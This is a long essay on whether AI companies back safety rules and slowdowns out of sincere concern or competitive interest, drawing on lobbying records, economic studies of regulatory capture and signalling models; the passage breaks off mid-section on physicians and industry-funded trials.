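On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The six companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check whether those controls work, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps.

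The signatories still disagreed about the accord's purpose. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord left open whether Congress should later turn the steps into law.

A company's signature on the accord is weak evidence of what the company wants. Signing required little of a company, and refusing would have annoyed a president with power over export licences and government contracts. Huang signed even though he had opposed a slowdown. The accord didn't limit how fast any company could move, so signing could neither help a trailing company catch up nor protect the leader.

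#### Sacks's charge and the replies

Sacks argued in September that nobody should pretend the motive for slowing down was altruistic. He said that if the companies believed superintelligence was too dangerous, they could agree not to build it. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* article, listed possible motives. A slower race would cut the enormous cost of training new models while the companies went on selling the ones they had, and rules might also keep out start-ups.

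OpenAI said it was postponing its share sale for safety reasons, but iNews24 cited a *New York Times* report that the company had been considering a delay since June because of doubts about its valuation. That is a fair reason to discount OpenAI's explanation for the postponement, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI was right to support pacing.

Sacks had made a similar charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for smaller companies, and that hurting start-ups would be foolish because many were its customers. Neither point applies to Anthropic's large rivals.

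In his later essays, Amodei acknowledges the accusations of regulatory capture and says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. Altman has argued that pacing is "in everyone's interest".

Competition law often forbids rivals to hold back a product together, which is why the companies don't just agree among themselves to stop. Amodei writes that some kinds of coordination would therefore need the government's support, and opponents have since brought an antitrust suit over the slowdown. Sacks, a venture capitalist, also has an interest in the outcome, because slower progress or stricter rules could reduce the value of AI investments.

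### Trailing companies that fought rules, and leaders that backed them

Many companies behind the frontier have opposed rules that might have slowed the leaders. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, said in June 2023 that a pause was "not plausibly implementable", as Mollman reported. Cohere, a start-up worth about $2 billion, had no model as good as GPT-4, so it could have kept working during the pause. Stability AI, another small company, was a partial exception. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, signed the pause letter but said publicly that he didn't agree with all of it.

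In November 2023 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the EU should regulate products that use AI rather than the models themselves. Mistral was seven months old and its released model scored 60% on MMLU, so strict duties for the largest models would have fallen on its American rivals first. France, Germany and Italy took a similar position in the negotiations. The EU's AI Act still exempted most of Mistral's early models from its strictest duties, but Mensch had hoped to build large ones. In July 2025 Mistral signed the EU's code of practice and joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the Act.

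Meta was behind its rivals both when it opposed SB 1047 and when it became the only large American developer to refuse the EU's code outright. Its business model probably influenced these decisions more than its rank did. Meta let anyone download and modify its Llama models, so a rule that held the original developer responsible for what others did with a model would have burdened it more than a company that kept its models on its own servers. DeepSeek, which also gives its models away, joined other Chinese companies in voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but it was not among the first signatories of the EU's code.

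Google is easier to compare with OpenAI because it also sold access to its best models. In June 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft wanted licences for the most capable models, Google told the US government that it preferred to leave oversight to existing agencies. Google's models were behind GPT-4 at the time. A licensing system might have slowed OpenAI, but it might also have made it harder for Google to overtake, and a powerful new agency could have regulated Google's other products too.

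OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that an agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Such a rule could protect a leading company like OpenAI, but Altman also wanted to spare small companies and open-source projects. Microsoft proposed licences for both the most capable models and the data centres that run them. It was one of the few companies that already owned such data centres, so the plan could have protected its cloud business.

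OpenAI was less enthusiastic about particular rules. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials the year before not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as inherently "high risk". In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress should deal with the subject instead. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership, though he had proposed licences himself two years earlier. OpenAI was at or near the front in both 2023 and 2025. Politics in Washington had changed more, as a president who opposed strict rules had replaced one who was open to them.

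OpenAI still faced criticism in 2026 over the gap between its general statements and its lobbying. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, accused the company of working against compulsory audits in Massachusetts and other states while its leaders called for restraint (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). OpenAI pointed to safeguards it was developing before any government required them, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. Bores had a grievance, because a campaign group that Brockman helped fund had opposed his run for Congress, but readers can check his accusation against lobbying records and testimony in each state.

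### What policy experts feared

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would leave the country with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. They were less concerned about companies using strict rules against each other.

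Wei and colleagues also counted how many of the 17 interviews raised each way of gaining influence:

- Setting the agenda, by steering which problems policymakers work on: 15.
- Advocacy, such as lobbying: 13.
- Influence over academic research, for instance through funding: 10.
- Managing the information that policymakers receive: 9.
- The status that policymakers attach to people in the industry: 7.
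- Influence over the media: 7.

The most obvious use of an open letter or a chief executive's essay is to set the agenda, so Musk could have influenced policy by signing the 2023 pause letter even though no laboratory paused. The letter helped make extreme risks a normal subject in Congress, and leading companies had to respond to it.

The interviews are evidence of how informed people thought influence worked, but not of how often companies succeeded. Wei and colleagues didn't draw a random sample, and an expert may mention agenda-setting because it is common or because other experts talk about it. The interviews also took place before the leading companies asked for a slowdown. Weak regulation may have seemed the obvious danger in 2024 partly because most companies were then fighting strong regulation.

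### What the record can show about motive

The table has 18 positions on pauses, pacing and binding rules, not counting the voluntary codes. Companies at or near the front supported the proposal in 8 of 10 cases, and companies that were behind did so in 3 of 8. If trailing companies were the main force behind such proposals, one would expect the opposite.

These counts depend heavily on Anthropic and Musk, who account for all but three of the supporting positions. Without them, companies near the front supported 3 of 5 proposals and companies behind supported none of 4. A company's successive positions also aren't independent, so the table has closer to seven observations than eighteen, and another author might have chosen different proposals. The table is enough to rule out the claim that trailing AI companies generally back strict safety rules, but not to estimate a reliable rate of support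 for companies ahead or behind.

Differences between companies are easier to see than the effects of rank. Anthropic supported compulsory testing both when it was behind and when it was ahead, Musk has feared AI since before he competed in it, and Meta opposed binding rules on models that it wanted to give away. Rank may still affect details such as which threshold a company prefers, how long a wait it asks for, or whether it wants the rule to apply to its own next model. Companies mostly negotiate those details in private, and public endorsements like "Dario is right" leave them out.

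The most informative public acts are those that would leave a company worse off if its stated reason were false. Musk's support for SB 1047 is one, since the bill would probably have covered xAI within months. Anthropic's delay in November is another, though outsiders can't yet tell how much the company gave up. Musk's signature in support of a pause in March 2023 is much less informative, because the pause would have favoured xAI and he expected nobody to agree to it.

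## Statistical studies of which firms support stricter rules

With only about seven AI companies to compare, researchers can't separate the effect of a company's rank from other differences. In older industries they can compare hundreds or thousands of firms, and they have studied which firms gain from safety and environmental rules, which lobby for those rules, and how companies find allies who appear independent.

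### Who gained from workplace and pollution rules

In the 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began inspecting American workplaces, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began limiting industrial pollution. In *Predation through Regulation* (1985; published in a journal in 1987), Bartel and Thomas estimated how the two agencies' rules affected manufacturers from 1974 to 1978. They argued that a firm could gain from a rule if it was more expensive for rivals to follow or if inspectors enforced it more strictly against them.

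They expected large, unionised firms in the Northeast and Midwest to benefit. Large firms could spread the fixed costs of compliance over more sales. Unions had often won safer workplaces already, so the rules mainly forced non-union rivals to catch up. Northern plants tended to be older, which made compliance more expensive, but northern firms gained an advantage from enforcement. Pollution law set tighter limits for new plants and for plants in areas with clean air, which mostly burdened the South and West, and OSHA also enforced its rules more intensively in those regions.

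Bartel and Thomas compared industries, not individual firms. They measured each industry's regulatory burden by its OSHA fines and its spending on running pollution controls. They tested whether the same burden had a different effect in industries with larger plants, more union members or more jobs in the North. They looked at wages as well as profits because workers may win a share of any extra profit.

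The table converts their estimates into percentages for an industry with average OSHA fines. Each row after the first changes one characteristic and keeps the others at their average.

| Industry | Effect on wages | Effect on return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +0.8% | −1.3% |
| No jobs in the Northeast or Midwest | −1.7% | −5.0% |
| 94% of jobs in the Northeast or Midwest | +3.7% | +3.1% |
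| No union coverage | −0.8% | −7.6% |
| 90% union coverage | +2.3% | +5.2% |

The average industry lost profits, but those that were heavily northern or unionised gained. Size mattered less for profits than Bartel and Thomas had expected. The benefit of larger plants stopped growing at about 205 workers, and industries with the largest plants lost profits on balance. Thomas's 1990 study of drug companies found a much clearer advantage for large firms.

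Small firms also faced more OSHA enforcement per worker, although that difference had almost disappeared by 1978. This is consistent with Pashigian's point that inspectors may visit small plants less often, because one visit to a plant with 20 workers counts as much per worker as ten visits to a plant with 200.

The northern manufacturers resemble trailing companies in that they had older plants and competed with newer ones elsewhere. Stricter rules for new plants protect the old ones, much as the scrubber requirement protected eastern coal. But the study doesn't show that northern firms lobbied for the rules.

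The weakest point of Bartel and Thomas's study is its use of industry averages. Unions in steel and car making, for example, won large raises in the 1970s for reasons that had little to do with safety inspections. Bartel and Thomas allowed for unionisation, workers' education and several other differences between industries, but they could easily have missed something that heavily regulated northern industries had in common. They also considered their profit figures less reliable than their wage figures.

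Bartel and Thomas called the effect "predation", a term that normally implies harm to consumers. They acknowledged that their argument was incomplete in this respect because they hadn't weighed the rules' benefits against their costs. Their estimates don't account for any injuries that OSHA inspections prevented.

### Who lobbied for a climate bill

Kennard directly studied lobbying on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed the bill in June 2009, but it stalled in the Senate.

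Alcoa, the largest American aluminium producer, was one of the bill's most vocal supporters, while its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if the bill became law. Smelting aluminium takes a lot of electricity. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power that covered nearly 70% of its smelting, whereas Noranda's only smelter bought its power from a utility that relied almost entirely on coal.

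To test whether this pattern was general, Kennard started with 8,216 publicly traded American firms in 276 industries. Kennard counted a firm as a supporter if it reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Compliance costs were estimated from location, because a carbon price raises electricity bills most where power stations burn coal. Kennard measured competitors' costs by the share of a firm's competitors in postal districts with above-median coal use and, separately, by the share in districts with coal reserves. Missing data reduced the two samples to 2,722 and 531 firms.

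Firms were more likely to support the bill if more of their competitors were in coal country. On either measure, a firm one standard deviation above the average had a chance of lobbying for the bill about 70% higher than the base rate. Few firms lobbied for it, so the absolute difference was small. If the base rate were 2%, for example, such a firm would have a 3.4% chance.

A firm's own location made little difference, and the estimate was not statistically significant. This fits the model badly, because in the model a firm's own cost should matter more than its rivals' average cost. Kennard suggests that a firm in coal country may have other advantages, such as newer equipment. The measure may also be too crude, since a postal district is a poor guide to one firm's costs, especially if the firm produces somewhere else. Averaging over many competitors partly cancels out such errors.

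Another weakness is that firms in the same industry have almost the same competitors. In an industry of 30 firms, the share of competitors in coal country can differ between firms by only about three percentage points. The result therefore probably depends mostly on comparisons between industries, although the theory is about rivals within an industry. Kennard controls for firms' size, productivity and market share, among other things, and warns that the estimates are only correlations.

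Share prices give some separate evidence about which firms were expected to gain. Kennard used the earlier relationship between manufacturers' returns and the stock market to predict their returns for the ten days after the House vote. Actual returns were lower than predicted on average, but in many industries a minority of firms did better. Investors apparently thought the bill would hurt most manufacturers and help a few, though other news during those ten days could also have affected individual firms.

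The supporters in Kennard's study need not have been behind. Alcoa, for instance, led its market.

### Why a company may want its own product restricted

A company can even gain from a stricter rule on a product it invented. When the patent on a pesticide expires, other manufacturers can sell cheap copies. The inventor may have a newer, patented pesticide that farmers would buy if they couldn't get the old one. If the old product still earns the inventor $5 million a year, and a ban would increase its profit from the new one by $30 million a year, the ban would leave the inventor $25 million a year better off.

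Perlman (2020), in *For Safety or Profit?*, tested whether companies act on this incentive. The main data were US tolerances, the limits on how much of each pesticide may remain on food, from 1996 to 2015. After controlling for each pesticide's main safety characteristics, Perlman found that companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes in these limits, according to Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019). Limits tended to become stricter on older, less lucrative products. Perlman also found public petitions in which companies asked for stricter limits on their own less profitable pesticides.

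Companies can bring about stricter pesticide limits because regulators depend on them for evidence. The EPA periodically re-examines old pesticides and can demand new studies. A company that wants to keep selling a product will pay for the studies. If it wants the product off the market, it can withhold them or send the agency evidence of a risk. Under a precautionary system, missing evidence counts against the product, and generic manufacturers may not have the data to defend it. In *Regulating Risk* (2023), Perlman attributes the stricter limits to this advantage in information rather than to the companies' political power.

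Perlman also read congressional testimony and found that innovative companies had lobbied for regulatory procedures that made it easier to remove old products. This helps explain how the opportunity arose, though the companies may have had other reasons to support those procedures.

Old pesticides often deserve stricter limits, which is the hardest problem for the study. Regulators approved many of them when less was known about their effects, and in 1996 Congress told the EPA to re-examine every existing limit within ten years. Perlman finds that neither safety nor obsolescence fully explains the pattern, but EPA scientists may have known of dangers that the study's measures of safety missed. A company might also decline to pay for new studies only because an old product no longer earns enough to justify them. The petitions are better evidence of strategy, since asking for a stricter limit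 takes some effort, but a company that sincerely thought its new product was safer might send the same petition.

#### Syngenta and metolachlor

Perlman's main example is the chemical company Syngenta. Metolachlor was the second most widely used weedkiller in the United States when Syngenta applied in 1996 to register a newer version, S-metolachlor. Syngenta said the new version worked as well at about 62.5% of the old version's dose. In 1999 it asked the EPA to cancel its own registration of the old version.

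Cancelling Syngenta's old registration would also have obstructed competitors, because a manufacturer could get a quick "me-too" registration for a generic pesticide only while a similar product was registered. Cedar Chemical applied for one in January 2000, and two other companies followed. Syngenta petitioned against all three applications. The EPA left Syngenta's old registration in place while it considered them, and approved them in March and April 2002.

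Syngenta sued on 6 March 2002 to stop the approvals, according to its statement in SeedQuest's *Syngenta sues US Environmental Protection Agency over proposed metolachlor registration* (2002). In a letter that month, Syngenta (2002) called the switch to S-metolachlor the "biggest environmental success story" of the EPA's programme to reduce pesticide risks, and wrote that the agency had required the company to phase out the old product.

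Court records give a less dramatic account. According to Tilley (2011) in *Syngenta Crop Protection, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, the EPA concluded in 1995 that most uses of metolachlor posed no unreasonable risk. Syngenta requested the cancellations voluntarily, and in 2002 the agency offered to let it withdraw its last request and stay in the market.

Perlman describes the lawsuit as a complaint that the EPA had failed to ban a dangerous pesticide. Judge Tilley decided narrower claims in 2011, in a case Syngenta had also filed in 2002. Syngenta argued that the EPA had let the generic companies rely on Syngenta's studies, had wrongly delayed the cancellation, and had treated Syngenta differently from other manufacturers. The EPA won on all three claims, and the judge didn't have to decide whether farmers should stop using metolachlor.

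That question was less settled than Syngenta's motive. If farmers can control the same weeds with 37.5% less chemical, the new version probably does less environmental damage. But generic metolachlor gave farmers another supplier, and the EPA had found its risks mostly acceptable. When the dispute began, neither Syngenta nor Cedar had given the agency enough information to compare the two products' risks.

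The companies in Perlman's study are innovators defending themselves against generic manufacturers, as brand-name drug companies do when they file citizen petitions. A trailing company seldom has a patented replacement ready. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a leading developer asking for a safety standard that its newest model could meet but its older models, which competitors can now match cheaply, could not.

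### Donations and independent-looking support

Regulators have reason to discount what a company tells them about a rule that affects its profits. They may give more weight to a charity or research group that agrees with the company, without knowing that the company has given it money. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, studied how often this might happen. They collected organisations' comments to US federal agencies on proposed rules from 2003 to 2016, and matched them with tax records of grants from large companies' charitable foundations.

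Of all possible pairs of a company and a non-profit, only 0.175% commented on the same rule in a given year. A donation from the company to the non-profit in that year or the year before raised the likelihood by 76%, to about 0.31%. Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair with itself in other years, so a lasting shared interest, such as a drug company's and a medical charity's interest in health, can't explain the increase. With their strictest controls, the increase was 46%, and donations made the year after a comment showed no such link, which suggests that companies weren't simply rewarding groups that had already helped them.

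Bertrand and colleagues then used software to compare the words in the comments, giving more weight to words that few other comments contained. After a donation, a non-profit's comments were more similar than usual to the donor's by about 6% of a standard deviation, which is a small difference and an imprecise estimate. Comments with similar words can express opposite views, so they also measured how negative each comment was. Donations made no clear difference to how closely the non-profits' tone matched their donors'. This makes it less likely that the non-profits were arguing against their donors, but it doesn't show that the non-profits agreed with their donors more.

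When an agency adopts a rule, it publishes a discussion of the comments it received. Bertrand and colleagues found that this discussion was more similar to a company's comment, by about 16% of a standard deviation, when a non-profit the company had recently given money to also commented. Agencies that usually name commenters also cited such companies about 33% more often. The estimates hardly changed when the researchers accounted for how much each company had spent lobbying the agency.

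These results suggest that regulators paid more attention to companies whose grantees had also commented, but not necessarily that regulators agreed with those companies. An agency may repeat a company's argument to reject it. A company may also donate more, write better comments and make more phone calls when a rule matters to it, and researchers can't observe the calls.

#### What a donation says about one group

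A donation can affect comments in at least two ways. It might lead a non-profit to change its position, or it might enable a group that already agreed with the company to comment when it couldn't otherwise afford to. Bertrand and colleagues think the timing makes the second explanation less plausible as a full account, because the company would have to pick out groups just as their views happened to coincide with its own, but they can't rule it out. Regulators could be misled in either case, since they would hear from more of the company's allies than they would without the donations.

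In 2010, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for affordable housing and credit for poor and minority families. The next year both told regulators that a proposed mortgage rule would keep people from buying homes. Bertrand and colleagues say they aren't alleging deception. A group that wants poor families to own homes had an obvious reason to oppose a rule that favoured large down payments, even without the bank's money.

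The averages therefore can't show that any one group sold its opinion. A regulator who learns of a donation can check whether the group held the same view before it received the money, and whether it ever opposes the donor. Most corporate giving also appears to be unrelated to politics. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, an earlier paper by Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), estimated that about 6.3% of it may be politically motivated, which is still 2.5 times as much as companies' political action committees give to candidates.

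Bertrand and colleagues could trace only grants from corporate foundations, not companies' direct donations or executives' personal gifts, which matter more in AI. A study limited to the same data would miss Musk's personal donations to the institute behind the 2023 pause letter.

### Applying these methods to AI companies

None of these studies was designed to compare leaders with trailing firms. The winners in Bartel and Thomas's study had older plants, the supporters in Kennard's had competitors in coal country, and the companies in Perlman's were ahead in technology but losing sales to generics. Either a market leader or a trailing firm could have any of these characteristics, so the results can't be combined to estimate how often trailing companies support strict rules.

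Lobbying records alone wouldn't show which AI companies support stricter rules, because US law requires lobbyists to disclose their clients, their payments, the topic and the agency they lobbied, but not what they asked for. A company that doubles its spending on AI lobbying might want a stricter rule or a weaker one. A researcher would have to add public statements, as Kennard did, or written comments on proposed rules, where companies explain what they want.

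The small number of companies is a harder problem to solve. Suppose a researcher found ten large AI developers, and four of the five trailing ones supported a bill while only one of the five leaders did. If support had nothing to do with rank, a split at least that favourable to the theory would still occur about one time in ten. Adding a thousand start-ups would make the sample larger, but most of them would be exempt from the bill, so they could support it without having to follow its rules.

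A better method might be to compare each company with itself as its rank changes, much as Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair with itself. Permanent differences, such as Musk's long-standing fear of AI, would then not affect the comparison. The researcher would still need companies whose ranks moved in opposite directions over the same period, because the technology and the politics change for all of them at once. Anthropic and xAI are one such pair, though both ended up supporting a slowdown.

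## Models and experiments on learning from an interested advocate

A policymaker who can't establish why a company supports a rule can still decide how much to believe its arguments, largely by considering whether anyone can check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into models in which an advocate can say anything and models in which an advocate can withhold evidence but can't lie.

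### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose a trailing company tells a regulator that the leader's next system will be dangerous, but offers no evidence. Economists call such claims "cheap talk". *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender advising a receiver whose decision affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The closer their interests are, the more the receiver can learn.

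For example, suppose the danger is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the regulator wants the rule's strictness to equal the danger. The company knows the danger but always wants the rule 10 points stricter, because the rule would slow its rival. It can't credibly report an exact figure, because if the regulator believed it, the company would add 10. But it can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 30. The regulator then sets the strictness at the middle of the reported range, which is 65 if the danger is above 30 and 15 if it is below. When the danger is exactly 30, the company wants a strictness of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it is indifferent between them. It prefers 15 when the danger is lower and 65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

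Without advice, the regulator would choose 50 and miss the right level by 25 points on average. The company's advice cuts the average error to 14.5 points. If the company wanted only 5 extra points, it could credibly distinguish three ranges, and the average error would be 10.3. If it wanted 25 or more extra points, the regulator would learn nothing from its advice.

The regulator also learns more when the company says the danger is low, since that leaves a range of 30 points instead of 70. People often give extra weight to an advocate who argues against his own interest, and in the model this is justified if they know what that interest is. Outsiders could easily have misjudged the interest when Ericsson's chief executive opposed the Huawei ban. Real policymakers usually have to guess at the size and direction of a company's bias, both of which the regulator in the model knows.

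Chung and Harbaugh tested a related situation. An expert, such as a salesperson with two products, recommends one of two actions and gains if the listener takes either, but the listener can also do nothing. People behaved largely as the theory predicts. Recommendations made them less likely to do nothing, but they partly discounted a recommendation when they knew the expert gained more from that action. Similarly, a company that would profit equally from a pause and a licensing law might give useful advice on which would work better, but not on whether either is needed.

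### Evidence that can be withheld but not forged

The leader's model is on sale, so the trailing company can test it and publish the results in enough detail for others to repeat the test. Suppose the result is a whole number from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very dangerous), each equally likely. The trailing company wants the regulator to think the model is dangerous, and it can publish the result or stay silent.

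If the regulator took silence to mean an average result of 3, a company that had found a 4 or 5 would publish. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a company with a 3 would do better to publish too. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a company with a 2 would also publish. A sceptical regulator should therefore take silence to mean a 1. Likewise, if a leader defending its own model could publish a result but doesn't, the regulator should presume that the result was bad.

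Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision-maker can get all the relevant information from one interested party, but only if the decision-maker understands that party's strategy and preferences and knows which facts matter.

This reasoning fails if the company may never have run the test. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that it did. A silent company may have no result, in which case the expected danger is still 3, or it may be hiding a 1 or a 2. Weighting these possibilities gives

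(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) / 0.7 = 2.6

A company with a 3 still publishes, but one with a 1 or 2 can now stay silent and be mistaken for a company that never tested. If the chance of a test were 90%, the regulator's estimate after silence would be 1.7. If it were 10%, the estimate would be 2.9, almost the same as with no information.

Companies can take advantage of this by not testing, as the pesticide makers in Perlman's study could. But a company may also have an innocent reason not to test, since tests cost money. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009) points out that when testing and reporting are costly, sellers might test and report too little or too much.

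#### Opposed advocates

Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition between advocates isn't generally enough to make up for a decision-maker being naive or poorly informed. But if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and sophistication.

In the example, a naive regulator who ignores silence never hears about a harmless result from the trailing company. The leader would publish a 1 or a 2, while the trailing company would publish a 4 or a 5. If both have tested the model, the regulator will hear about any result that matters without interpreting anyone's silence. If each has only a 50% chance of having tested it, a very dangerous result stays hidden half the time, because only the trailing company would publish it.

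This is a reason to let competitors like Viasat submit evidence even when their motives are obvious. Competitors can contribute less evidence about AI systems that companies use only internally, since rivals can't test them. Relying on competitors also fails when their interests coincide. For example, a leader and a trailing company that both want to keep newcomers out may each have evidence that an audit requirement is unnecessary, and neither will publish it.

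### Complying before the law requires it

A company can also try to persuade a regulator by doing something expensive. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, considers a firm that adopts a cleaner technology before any law requires it. The government wants what is best for society but, unlike the firms, doesn't know how much the technology costs. One of the two firms can use it more cheaply than the other. By adopting it early, this firm shows the government that compliance is affordable. If the government then requires both firms to use the technology, the more efficient firm profits because its rival's costs rise by more.

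Denicolò assumes that the rival's costs rise by enough for the efficient firm to gain, whether the technology is cheap or expensive. The efficient firm therefore wants the rule in either case, and the government learns nothing from a mere announcement that compliance is cheap.

In a numerical example of the model, the price is again 100 minus total output, and both firms start with unit costs of zero. The clean technology costs the efficient firm either 5 or 12 per unit, and costs its rival 20 more per unit.

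| | Clean technology costs 5 | Clean technology costs 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit the efficient firm gives up by complying early and alone | 211 | 469 |
| Profit it gains per period once the rule binds both firms | 358 | 185 |

If the rule lasts one period, a firm with a cost of 5 gives up 211 to gain 358 by complying early, so doing so is worthwhile. A firm with a cost of 12 would give up 469 to gain 185, so it won't comply early. The government can then safely infer from early compliance that the technology is cheap.

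If the rule will last three periods, even a firm with a cost of 12 gains 555, enough to repay the 469. Suppose the government initially thinks there is a 25% chance that compliance is cheap, and that each unit made with the old technology causes 20 of harm. The rule then makes society better off by 300 per period if compliance is cheap and worse off by 207 if it isn't. In the equilibrium that Denicolò considers most reasonable, a high-cost firm complies early about half the time. Seeing a firm comply early should therefore make the government only 41% confident that compliance is cheap, and the government sometimes adopts a rule that makes society worse off.

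Denicolò gives two examples. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked California's air regulator to base its new standards on it. The industry association strongly opposed the rules, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them, and the industry became more concentrated afterwards. In the mid-1980s, DuPont left an alliance of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) producers and lobbied for tighter limits on CFCs. It held patents on substitutes and gained substantial market power when the limits took effect. DuPont's profit is not an argument against the limits, because CFCs destroy the ozone layer.

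Firms may exceed the legal standard for other reasons, such as pleasing customers or heading off regulation. A firm that hopes to head off a rule doesn't want it to pass, whereas the firm in Denicolò's model may lobby for it. Some firms with low costs may also avoid revealing them. The Erb Institute's *When Does It Pay for Companies to Signal That They Are “Green?”* summarises research by Lyon and Maxwell, who warn that a company that shows its costs are low can become a target for strict enforcement. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that compliance is expensive just because no firm has voluntarily exceeded the standard.

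Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait and its training delay fit Denicolò's model about as well as they fit a sincere worry about AI, because a law that Anthropic helped bring about might repay the expense. They are evidence that Anthropic can bear the expense of such measures, but weaker evidence of how a 60-day wait would affect a smaller laboratory.

### Telling people about the conflict

These models assume that listeners understand an advocate's incentives and respond correctly to them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure of an advocate's interests, an obvious way to help listeners do this, can leave them worse off.

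In one experiment, people called estimators guessed the value of the coins in a jar and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had better information about the jar. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, and a note beneath the suggestion told the estimator this, according to Decision Science News. Other advisers earned more the higher their estimator guessed, and the experimenters disclosed this conflict to only some of the estimators.

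Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict. These estimators did not discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than estimators who did not know about the conflict, while the advisers earned more. In a hypothetical case, an adviser suggests $20 for a jar worth $15, and an uninformed estimator takes off $2 and guesses $18. If disclosure leads the adviser to suggest $25, an informed estimator who takes off $5 guesses $20, which is further from the true value despite the larger discount.

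The researchers got the same result in 2011 with house prices in Pittsburgh. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah 2011) reviews further studies on why advisers behave this way. Many of those who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, although a smaller group exaggerated less because they expected listeners to reject an obvious exaggeration. People also judged it less unethical to mislead somebody who had received a warning.

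Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a study in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then guessed the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe. Their guesses rose with the phone numbers. Cain adds that most people think of a conflict of interest as conscious corruption, though research suggests that the bias is more often unintentional. A policymaker who decides that a chief executive is sincere may therefore discount the executive's advice too little.

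Disclosure can even make people more likely to follow advice they distrust. In another experiment, advisers recommended one of two rolls of a die for prizes. Roll A was worth more than twice as much on average as roll B, but some advisers received a prize only if the chooser took B. When these advisers recommended B, 52% of choosers followed the advice if the adviser's interest was hidden, compared with 81% if the adviser revealed it. Choosers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser and less comfortable rejecting the advice.

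Choosers were less likely to follow the bad advice if they decided in private, had time to think, or learned about the conflict of interest from someone other than the adviser. The pressure to follow advice is therefore probably greater for a senator meeting a chief executive than for an agency official reading comments.

#### When a second opinion helps

Loewenstein and colleagues report that people took a single piece of conflicted advice nearly at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. When they had advice from two people, one with a conflict and one without, they gave the conflicted advice less weight. But this worked properly only if all of the following were true:

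- The listener knew that one adviser was unbiased.
- The listener knew that the other had a conflict.
- The conflicted advice was clearly biased.
- Both pieces of advice arrived at the same time.

Debates over AI rules seldom meet all four conditions, since many of the people who know most about advanced models work for the companies that build them. Listeners may also not seek a second opinion. Robertson (2011) found that laypeople seem to be poor judges of when they need unbiased advice.

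The evidence on disclosure from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews studies of laws that made drug companies reveal their payments to doctors. After Massachusetts passed one, doctors prescribed fewer branded antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, but also fewer generic ones. A federal law hardly changed the average payment, and companies then paid more money to fewer doctors. Another study found that, in states that publicly posted the payments, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less and those who had accepted more than $100 received more. These changes in how companies and doctors behaved don't show that patients became better at judging advice.

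### Physicians and industry-funded trials

People can also discount an interested advocate's evidence too much, or discount the wrong evidence. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim, who had criticised the price of Colcrys, and several colleagues published an experiment on how physicians respond to drug-company funding. The physicians' blog Science-Based Medicine quotes the study at length. The researchers invited 503 specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part. Each read summaries of three trials of invented drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina.

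The researchers wrote 27 summaries, one for each combination of three drugs, three levels of rigour and three funding statements. The funding statement named a drug company with financial ties to the lead author, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or was missing. Every physician saw each level of rigour once and each funding statement once, in random combinations. All the trials reported benefits of similar size.

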